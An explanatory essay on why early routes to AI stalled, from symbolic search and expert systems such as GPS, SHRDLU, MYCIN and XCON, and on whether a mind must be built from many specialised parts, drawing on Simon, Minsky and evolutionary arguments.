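# Why shortcuts to artificial intelligence stalled, and whether a mind must be built from many parts

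## What counts as a shortcut to machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as reason, plan, use language and make sense of what they see. Since before the field had a name, researchers have disagreed about how much of a mind they would have to build themselves. Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had already developed the theory of the general-purpose computer, proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. He then estimated how much work it would take to write a program that could play it well.

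Turing doubted that the program would need more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half of what he reckoned the Encyclopaedia Britannica held. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, provided they never had to throw anything away. Working 365 days a year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits. Turing thought a faster method desirable and suggested one.

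Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then teaching it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the mechanism would be easy to program and education could do the rest. He did not expect the first "child machine" to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, the alterations as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a likely remedy, while evolution has only random mutations. He had tried teaching a small machine by reward and punishment, but admitted that the experiment was not really a success.

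For decades few readers of the paper reached the passage about the child. In Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik complains that everybody stops after the first section, and she credits the machine learning boom with drawing attention back to the passage.

### Two opposite shortcuts

People who accuse AI researchers of taking shortcuts can mean two nearly opposite things. A *single-principle shortcut* is an attempt to get general intelligence from one compact mechanism, such as logical deduction, without the many parts that a mind may need. A *hand-coding shortcut* is an attempt to write in the knowledge or structure that a mind would otherwise have to learn or evolve. Researchers who take the hand-coding shortcut may well agree that a mind contains a great deal, but they hope to save years of learning by entering it directly.

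Turing's sixty programmers would have spent fifty years hand-coding, which is slow for a shortcut. His child machine avoids that labour but assumes that a little mechanism is enough to start from. He allowed that one might instead build a complete system of logical inference into the child and fill most of its storage with definitions and propositions.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, thought a machine meant to learn like a child needed much more built-in knowledge. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (2007) argued that a billion years of evolution have given babies useful assumptions about the world, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and that a robot child should have them too. He expected that a machine starting from nothing would take a long time just to infer that three-dimensional objects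 exist.

McCarthy's main evidence was an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. One group watched an object pass behind a screen and, a moment later, another object come out on the far side, timed as if the first had hit it. A control group saw nothing. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed both groups two versions of the event, one in which the objects collided and one in which the first object stopped short and the second moved anyway. The control babies looked at both versions for the same time. The babies who had seen the screened event looked longer at the version without contact, which suggests that it surprised them. McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how things move. The result does not rule out very fast learning in the first two months, but it does make it doubtful that a baby starts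 out like a blank notebook, and if a child needs a lot of built-in mechanism, somebody or something has to supply it.

### Rules, search and learned weights

For most of the field's first decades, programmers wrote the rules that machines reasoned with. This approach, called *symbolic AI*, represents the world in explicit symbols and applies the rules to them. Turing had sketched how this might work in a child machine with built-in logic. The machine stores two facts: "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives an order to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any order it derives this way.

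Finding the right derivation takes *search*, which means trying candidates until one meets a condition. Turing's example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that starts at 51 and counts upwards succeeds on its thirty-first try, at 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Reasoning is harder because, as Turing pointed out, the rules permit a very large number of next steps at each stage of a logical argument. Choosing well among them, he said, separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one.

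A *neural network* works without such hand-written rules. It consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that over 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how the early layers of an image-processing network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These features form as training changes the weights, without a programmer specifying them.

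The usual way to train a network is *gradient descent*. A program runs the network on an example and expresses its error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a great many times with more examples. The procedure is a *general learning method* because it hardly depends on what the examples are about, so people can apply it to many tasks with little design for each.

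A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single letter. The loss for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 3.0 for a probability of one in twenty, so a lower loss means better predictions. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

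All of this fits into 200 lines of code. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of that length that trains a small language model and runs it. Karpathy writes that everything he left out "is just efficiency." The model has about 4,000 weights and learns from a list of people's names, letter by letter. After a thousand updates, it prints twenty made-up names.

The remark slightly understates what "everything else" involves. *Understanding Language Model Mechanisms Through the MicroGPT Framework* (2026) reports that real models of this family have billions of weights and learn from trillions of tokens. Their developers also filter the data, then train the model further on chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Even so, the procedure that sets the weights fits in a few pages, far less space than the billions of numbers it produces would need.

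### One history, two diagnoses

People draw opposite lessons from the same failures because they have different shortcuts in mind. One example is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a machine common sense by writing it down as rules. In 2021, IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* described it as still nowhere near general intelligence. Critics of single principles object that Cyc used logical deduction in place of an entire mind, while critics of hand-coding object that people typed in what the machine should have learned.

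Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, blamed the failures of artificial intelligence as a field on the search for a single essence of intelligence. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, blamed them on the habit of building in human knowledge. Their remedies conflict, since Yudkowsky wants designers to build in more structure and Sutton wants them to build in less.

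A program like Cyc took both shortcuts at once, so its failure doesn't show whether either one alone would fail. Cases where designers took only one, either a learning method with little built-in structure or a design with many hand-built parts, are more informative. Even in those cases, a long stall doesn't prove that the principle is wrong. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and by the 1990s, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, they were as unfashionable as symbolic AI. They took off only after researchers had far more data and much faster chips, and they then proved successful at image recognition at least.

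### The aggregation argument

The suspicion of single principles has a more ambitious form, which draws on biology as well as on the history of AI. It is the *aggregation argument*, and it has four steps:

1. Attempts to reach general intelligence by compact approaches stalled.
2. Evolution built minds by accumulating many specialised parts.
3. So intelligence has no compact recipe.
4. So methods that lack the parts will hit a wall, meaning a point beyond which they stop improving, or improve too slowly to matter, however much anyone spends on them.

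The claims about AI's past and about evolution could both be true and the conclusion still false, because the word "recipe" is ambiguous. It can mean a description of the finished mind or a procedure that produces one. A mind with thousands of distinct parts has no short description, but a short procedure might still produce it. Natural selection is a short procedure in which organisms reproduce with variations, some variants leave more offspring than others, and this repeats. Gradient descent is another, in which a few pages of code set billions of weights. Turing's comparison of the experimenter with natural selection relies on the same distinction between description and procedure.

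A defender can answer that evolution had a billion years and a whole planet to work with, and that a procedure that needs so much is no use to an engineer. This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion from "there is no compact recipe" to "the compact recipes need too much time and too many resources", and those requirements have to be measured.

The prediction that shortcuts will stall also depends on the assumption that a method lacks the parts of a mind unless somebody builds them in. Training might form those parts without anyone designing them. In that case, a person could accept all of the argument's claims about the complexity of minds and still expect a general learning method to produce machine intelligence.

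### Three kinds of aggregate

Whether a system "has parts" therefore depends on what counts as a part. A *subsystem* is a part that does a particular job inside a larger system and can be distinguished from the other parts by what it does or by what fails when it is removed. For example, a filter that blocks harmful text in a chatbot is a subsystem, because removing it lets the harmful text through but otherwise leaves the chatbot working as before.

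People can design the subsystems and join them together. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) calls this "architectural modularity" and recommends it as a way to separate the parts that produce correct sentences from the parts that use language to get things done. These two abilities rely on different networks in the human brain.

Subsystems can also form inside a single network during training, which the same paper calls "emergent modularity". Developers choose the data and the training objective, and any division of labour arises from those, so it is not visible in the design. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) starts from this difficulty. Nobody explicitly built a separation between formal and functional mechanisms into current language models, so researchers have to look inside them to learn whether it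 exists.

Developers can also combine whole models and tools into a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An AI agent uses tools such as a memory and a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. A *harness*, also called "scaffolding", is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and prompts and controls the steps it takes.

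If designs with hand-built parts outperformed everything else, that would directly support the argument. If trained networks developed specialised parts, that would support the idea that minds need parts but undercut the idea that compact methods cannot supply them. A successful harness is the most ambiguous case, because people designed the aggregate but a general learning method produced its central component. Interpreting its success requires finding out how much the design and the component each contribute.

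### Necessary, sufficient or most practical

The claim that intelligence needs many parts can also be stronger or weaker. It can mean that many parts are *necessary*, which a single generally intelligent system without them would refute, or that they are *sufficient*, so that enough of them would produce general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum attributes a claim of the second kind to the symbolic AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who expected broad intelligence to come from enough structured facts and premises. Yudkowsky does not believe that having many subsystems is sufficient. He thinks intelligence requires particular subsystems doing the right things in the right way, and that complexity added for its own sake makes matters worse.

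The remaining claim is that assembling parts is the *most practical route*, meaning that it is cheaper, quicker or more dependable than alternatives that might also work. Authors move between these claims. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* suggests that models which succeed at real-life language use "will need to be" modular, which is a claim of necessity. It also makes the practical judgement that separation by design is perhaps the most fail-safe path, but evidence for that would not show that modularity is necessary.

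Practical judgements also go out of date. Turing made one when he preferred the child machine to the sixty programmers, at a time when he considered ten million binary digits a practicable amount of storage. Neither he nor anyone else in 1950 could have estimated what a network with billions of weights would require.

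## Why did programs built on logic, search and expert rules stall?

Symbolic AI began with logic, where the rules were already written down. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Trying the rules in every order would have taken far too long, so the program mostly worked backwards. It started with the theorem, looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would produce it in one step, and then tried to prove whatever that step still required.

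The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in the book. Its inventors listed the program as a co-author when they wrote up the results, but Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish a paper by a machine. The results were impressive for 1956, though the subject suited a machine unusually well because five axioms and a few rules contained everything relevant to the problem.

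### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon next tried to separate problem solving from any particular subject with their General Problem Solver (GPS), which appeared in about 1957. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists the program's three components: a set of states with operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding differences between states, and a table that connects each difference with operators that might reduce it. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks an operator from the table and applies it. If the operator cannot be applied to the current state, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and works on that subgoal in the same way. This method is called *means-ends analysis*. Newell and Simon recalled in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that many of the ideas came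 from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* gives a short trace of the method on a logic problem, where the goal is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. The two sides of the "and" are in the wrong order. The table connects this difference with a rule for swapping sides, which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
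2. The left side now has an "if ... then" where the goal has an "or". GPS tries one rule, finds that making it fit would be no easier than the problem it started with, and drops it. A second rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R", which matches the goal.

The loop isn't specific to logic, so the same code can work on a puzzle if it is given different states, operators and a different table. But a person has to write the table, and a good table already contains much of the knowledge that makes the problem easy.

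The loop also relies on removing differences one at a time, which can fail with only three toy blocks. Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that first puts A on B has to take it off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under both blocks.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon thought that programs like these supported a general claim about minds, that a *physical symbol system* "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system holds patterns that stand for things, combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. A pattern stands for an object if the system can use the pattern to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. By "necessary" they meant that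 anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out to be a symbol system, and by "sufficient" that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence.

The hard part is organising the symbol system. Symbol systems in this sense closely resemble general-purpose computers, so the hypothesis narrows down the kind of machine but leaves open what to build on it. IEEE Spectrum's summary, that enough facts and premises would eventually add up to broad intelligence, makes the hypothesis sound more like a recipe than it was. Newell and Simon denied that there was any "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that makes things alive.

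Their second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by *heuristic search*, generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes a test for a solution. On this view, playing chess and proving theorems are the same kind of activity. But the number of candidates grows very quickly.

### The combinatorial explosion

If there are *B* choices at every step, a search *D* steps deep must examine *B*ᴰ sequences. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, must examine 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead raises the number to about 2.3 trillion. This exponential growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*.

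Faster computers let a program look only slightly further ahead. A machine that examines a million lines a second would need 26 days to look eight moves ahead. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in under forty minutes, but would need 32 days to look two moves further.

The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for leaving out lines that probably don't matter. Chess programs also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. At best, this reduces the number of lines to roughly its square root, as if each position allowed about 6 moves instead of 35.

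| Moves ahead | Lines with 35 choices | Lines with 6 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,296 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 million |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 2.2 billion |
| 16 | 5.1 septillion | 2.8 trillion |

The right-hand column also reaches the trillions, only eight moves later. Newell and Simon likewise concluded from twenty years of experience that selectivity usually postpones the explosion by slowing the branching, but does not prevent it.

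They made an exception for problems with so much structure that the next step is always clear. To solve *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D*, one subtracts *CX* from both sides, then *B*, then divides by *A* − *C*. Each step has only one branch, so the number of paths to search stays at one however many steps the solution takes.

A better description of a problem can also remove the need for search. Suppose somebody cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A program with what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience" could try every arrangement. But once somebody thinks of the colours, no search is needed to show that the task is impossible. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

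Strong chess players seem to benefit from something similar. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs explored up to a million or more. They estimated that a master-level player might need around 50,000 stored patterns. Knowledge can evidently replace a lot of search, but someone still has to put it into the program.

### SHRDLU and the first-step fallacy

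SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his PhD at MIT around 1970, stored a complete description of a very small world, a simulated table holding coloured blocks and pyramids. Its user typed English sentences about these objects. The program analysed each sentence's grammar, turned its meaning into instructions, and ran these against the stored description. It could move blocks and answer questions about what it had done earlier. It also queried impossible or ambiguous commands. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it asked which one.

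The applied mathematician James Lighthill, whose survey of the field opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), admired the thesis but thought it had overexcited the researchers who took it as a sign that AI was working after all. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough to hold a slow conversation about a table. The program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems only because there was so little to talk about. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to make this method fail in a wider world.

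In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), looking back on decades of debate, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the assumption that early programs lie on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart had compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus argued that programmers make a toy domain manageable by removing the background that people rely on to understand anything, so it is not a small piece of the everyday world.

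Simon pointed out that SHRDLU answered questions about which blocks it owned by checking whether they carried the label "owned". The program had no way to represent what owning something involves, such as being able to sell it or object when somebody takes it, and adding more blocks would not have given it one.

Even if Dreyfus is right, a toy success can be a first step, but researchers have to say which of the real difficulties their toy domain still contains. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, but they had to cope with real air, and they were progress towards crossing the Atlantic. Winograd's blocks world left out real difficulties such as ownership.

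### Lighthill's diagnosis and McCarthy's reply

Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, an outsider to the field, for an independent view, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

Lighthill also argued that programs worked when their designers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about a particular subject. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, did well because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail. The best chess programs reached the standard of an English county club player, and Lighthill credited that to the people who had devised the formula for scoring positions, writing that "the intelligence contribution is human." He thought it unrealistic to expect, before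 the end of the century, a general system that could organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is normally a device for reducing it. Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human knowledge. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also said chess experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine matters even more than the scoring formula.

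McCarthy also defended AI as a subject of its own. Lighthill had sorted the field into practical automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he considered a failure. McCarthy thought this left out the main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems that used ordinary control engineering. McCarthy answered that these had radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would need AI.

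But McCarthy also criticized his own field. He complained of papers that announced a computer had done something for the first time without explaining how. He wrote that people occasionally proposed a general scheme that would supposedly handle any problem once it had the right knowledge. One of his examples was GPS, which had led to published predictions that failed. He still thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually. He also had a £250 bet on better computer chess by 1978, which he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program that year.

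Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed less about the programs than about what they showed. Both thought a capable program needed a lot of knowledge. Lighthill took this as evidence of how little the machine contributed, while McCarthy thought it set the research problem of how a program should represent what people know. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers expected to need progress on representation before machines could acquire much knowledge on their own.

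The introduction to an archived copy of the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Government funding also began to shrink in the United States, where Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". This was the first "AI winter". Extravagant predictions probably damaged confidence as much as the programs' limits did, since a program that played decent club chess disappointed only people who expected a grandmaster.

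### Expert systems

If programs needed detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, a business could supply it. An *expert system* combines rules gathered from specialists with an *inference engine*, a program that applies them. People who build expert systems set aside the goal of general intelligence, at least for the time being, to make something useful.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used around 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*. Another rule gave the same conclusion a strength of 0.7 based on where the infection had probably entered the body. When both rules applied, MYCIN started with 0.6 and added 70% of the gap between 0.6 and 1: 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88. It worked backwards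 from possible diagnoses, asking the doctor for the facts that the relevant rules required.

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten meningitis cases. Eight outside experts judged treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, less experienced doctors and a student, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who or what had produced each plan. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual specialists. The test was small, and the experts were judging plans on paper. Still, a fairly simple program had matched specialists at a task that takes people years to learn. Stanford never put MYCIN into routine clinical use.

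XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation, made money. Customers ordered computers as long lists of components, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how everything fitted together. McDermott found that, like the algebra problem, this task needed very little search, because at almost every step XCON's rules determined what to do next. Digital estimated by 1989 that XCON and its companion programs were bringing in more than $40 million a year. That is the company's own figure, but Digital had no obvious reason to keep running a program that didn't work.

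The preface to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, reported substantial agreement that expert systems were a technological breakthrough, but controversy over whether they had contributed anything to science.

Their main technical weakness was *brittleness*, a tendency to fail badly just outside the situations the rules covered. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives an example. When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rule about replacing the lost fluids, which any doctor would know to do.

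The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* why a program like this cannot detect its mistake. Suppose a programmer enters the facts that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat. The program concludes that Fluffy is a mammal, but it would work the same way if "cat" were replaced with "g0537". People connect the symbols to the world when they type in a question and interpret the answer. A doctor using MYCIN can therefore catch a foolish recommendation. Without a doctor, MYCIN is much less safe than its test scores suggest.

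Rules also took a lot of work to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about sixty changes a week, and each one might interfere with rules that other people had written. Using knowledge had let XCON avoid the explosion in computing time, but people had to keep updating that knowledge because Digital kept bringing out new products.

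The market crashed in the late 1980s. IEEE Spectrum attributes the crash to hardware, since many expert systems ran on specialised machines that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. A product can lose its market because its hardware costs too much, however good its software is, so this second winter is weaker evidence about intelligence than people sometimes assume. Brittleness and difficult maintenance are better reasons to doubt that rules alone would have led to general intelligence, because these problems would have remained on any hardware. Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down the missing common sense as well, in Cyc.

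### Too few parts, too little learning or too little computing power?

Under the aggregation argument, this record is evidence that the programs lacked necessary parts. GPS fits that description best because it relied on a single loop. In Daedalus, Seymour Papert of MIT similarly criticized both the rule-writers and the neural network researchers for seeking one universal mechanism. He said that knowing how life began does not explain what a tiger looks like, and that a mechanism common to all thinking might explain just as little about falling in love or playing chess. Newell and Simon themselves suspected that people's superiority in seeing and hearing came partly from special-purpose machinery in the eye and ear.

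But the later programs did have many parts. SHRDLU combined a grammar, a model of the table, a planner and a record of the conversation, yet it could discuss only blocks. XCON had thousands of rules but could not play even a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Someone who thinks a mind needs many parts can reply that these programs had the wrong ones. That may be true, but they would then need to say which parts are the right ones, and the failures of GPS and XCON don't settle that.

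Lack of computing power explains the slow progress in chess quite well. Newell and Simon considered brute-force search unpromising in 1976. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, using a scoring formula that still relied heavily on human experts. Delaying the combinatorial explosion was enough, because a program needs to look only a limited number of moves ahead to beat a person. A program that runs a million times faster can look fewer than four moves further ahead if it considers 35 choices at each move, but nearly eight if it considers 6. However, more speed would not have helped MYCIN treat its cholera patient.

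The programs' inability to learn would explain the widest range of failures. Lighthill judged machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" and thought the money spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later used neural networks to recognise characters at Bell Laboratories, and IEEE Spectrum reports that American banks soon adopted the technique for processing cheques. Trained networks later handled speech and translation too. In each case people had struggled to write down rules for something they could do without knowing how they did it. XCON's maintenance bill reflected a milder form of the same problem, since the program could not learn from experience and its staff had to enter changes by hand.

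These explanations overlap. Neural networks needed more data and faster chips than were available in 1973, so a researcher who had chosen learning over rules then would have stalled too. The history supports the claim that hand-written knowledge was a bottleneck, but gives much less support to the claim that these programs needed more specialised parts.

### What still works

People still use symbolic methods for problems they can state exactly. Engineers, for example, check chip designs and software with *satisfiability solvers*, which search for a way to make a large set of logical conditions true together. Newell and Simon had complained that search programs used what they learned at one point in the search tree only at that point, and so had to rediscover the same facts elsewhere. Modern solvers largely avoid this repetition. When a solver reaches a dead end, it works out which choices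 caused the conflict and adds a condition that rules out that combination everywhere in the rest of the search.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a solver to study whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many for any computer to try. The solver needed only about two days on a supercomputer because it could exploit the problem's structure. In the worst cases, however, the running time still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

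*Planners* descend fairly directly from GPS. They search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and they handle subgoals that interfere with one another better than GPS did. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent used a planner to plan the activities of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Engineers could describe the spacecraft's equipment and the effects of each command in advance.

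*Proof checkers* such as Lean avoid the search. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the work grows with the length of the proof rather than the number of candidate proofs. In Newell and Simon's terms, a proof checker performs the test but does not generate the proofs, which can come from a mathematician or a trained neural network.

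## Why would evolution build a mind out of many parts?

The combinatorial explosion is a problem for evolution as well as for programmers. Mutations are random, and even a single protein has more possible forms than evolution has had time to try. Yet evolution has produced brains. Simon (1962), who helped create GPS, offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity*, arguing that complicated things evolve much faster if they can form from smaller pieces that hold together on their own.

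### The two watchmakers

Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

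Suppose either man has a 1% chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each at the first attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. That is roughly twice too high. He charged Hora five parts' worth of work for each attempt, which is about what an interruption costs, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten parts. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker must handle to get *n* of them in place without a break is

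((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

This means Tempus places about 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora places 10.6 per subassembly, or 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. At ten seconds a part, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of work without sleep.

The argument still holds after the correction, and Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously. But how much Hora gains depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

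| Chance of a call per part | Parts Tempus handles | Parts Hora handles | Tempus's time compared with Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |

If nobody calls, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has the extra work of joining his subassemblies together.

In the biological version, molecules drift into a small space and may drift apart again before they form anything stable. Stable combinations last and can be used to build larger ones, so the process needs no foresight. The time it takes grows with the number of levels. In groups of ten, a thousand parts make three levels and a million make six, so the larger system takes only about twice as long if many subassemblies can form at the same time. Simon concluded that, among possible complex forms, hierarchies "are the ones that have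 the time to evolve."

Simon described such systems as *nearly decomposable*, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem but only weakly between subsystems. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If somebody heats the building unevenly, the cubicles within each room reach about the same temperature in a few hours, but the rooms take days to even out. After those few hours, one thermometer per room is enough for many purposes. A biologist can likewise study a liver without following every molecule in the rest of the body.

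Simon knew that comparisons between such different things can mislead, but the ecologist Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, thinks the similarities Simon found go well beyond metaphor. Even so, they don't quite support the aggregation argument. Hora's method requires many subassemblies, but they could be copies of a few designs. Simon pointed out that hierarchies usually contain only a few kinds of component in many arrangements, as proteins consist of twenty kinds of amino acid, so people can often describe them briefly. Anyone who thinks a mind needs thousands of *different* mechanisms has to explain the variety some other way.

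He also suggested that people may see hierarchies everywhere partly because they cannot make sense of anything else. A complex system without clear subsystems might be too hard to describe or even to notice. A scientist who looks for parts in a brain and finds some has not shown that those parts explain everything the brain does.

### Minsky's case for diversity

In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that was meant to copy a structure of toy blocks, using a camera and a mechanical hand. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces Minsky's theory of the mind partly to this project. The robot took years of work and hundreds of small programs for tasks such as moving, seeing and grasping. It could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which shapes were likely. SHRDLU avoided these problems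 because its blocks existed only in the computer's memory.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described a mind as a great many simple processes, which he called agents. None of them is intelligent by itself. Recognising an apple, for example, activates separate agents for its colour, shape and taste, and others for what apples cost or where to find them. When a person solves a problem, another kind of agent, a "K-line", records which agents were active and can reactivate them when a similar problem comes up. The agents need not share a language or a way of storing knowledge.

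In the book section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky writes that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent. He attributes intelligence to the diversity of human abilities rather than to a single perfect principle. He thought that a person who understands a thing in several ways can switch when one fails, instead of getting stuck like someone who has only one.

The robot is rather weak evidence for such a general claim. No single method Minsky and Papert tried in the 1960s let it see blocks reliably, but a better method might have. Minsky's point about switching is more persuasive, because even a good method fails in some cases, and a second one is useful if it fails in different cases.

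### Cosmides and Tooby against the general-purpose learner

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby reached a similar view by reasoning from natural selection. They wrote in 1992, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build simple and general principles into its designs. They thought understanding an organism was more like taking apart an unfamiliar machine than doing physics. Their position became one of the main sources of *massive modularity*, the hypothesis that the human mind consists largely of many specialised mechanisms shaped by natural selection.

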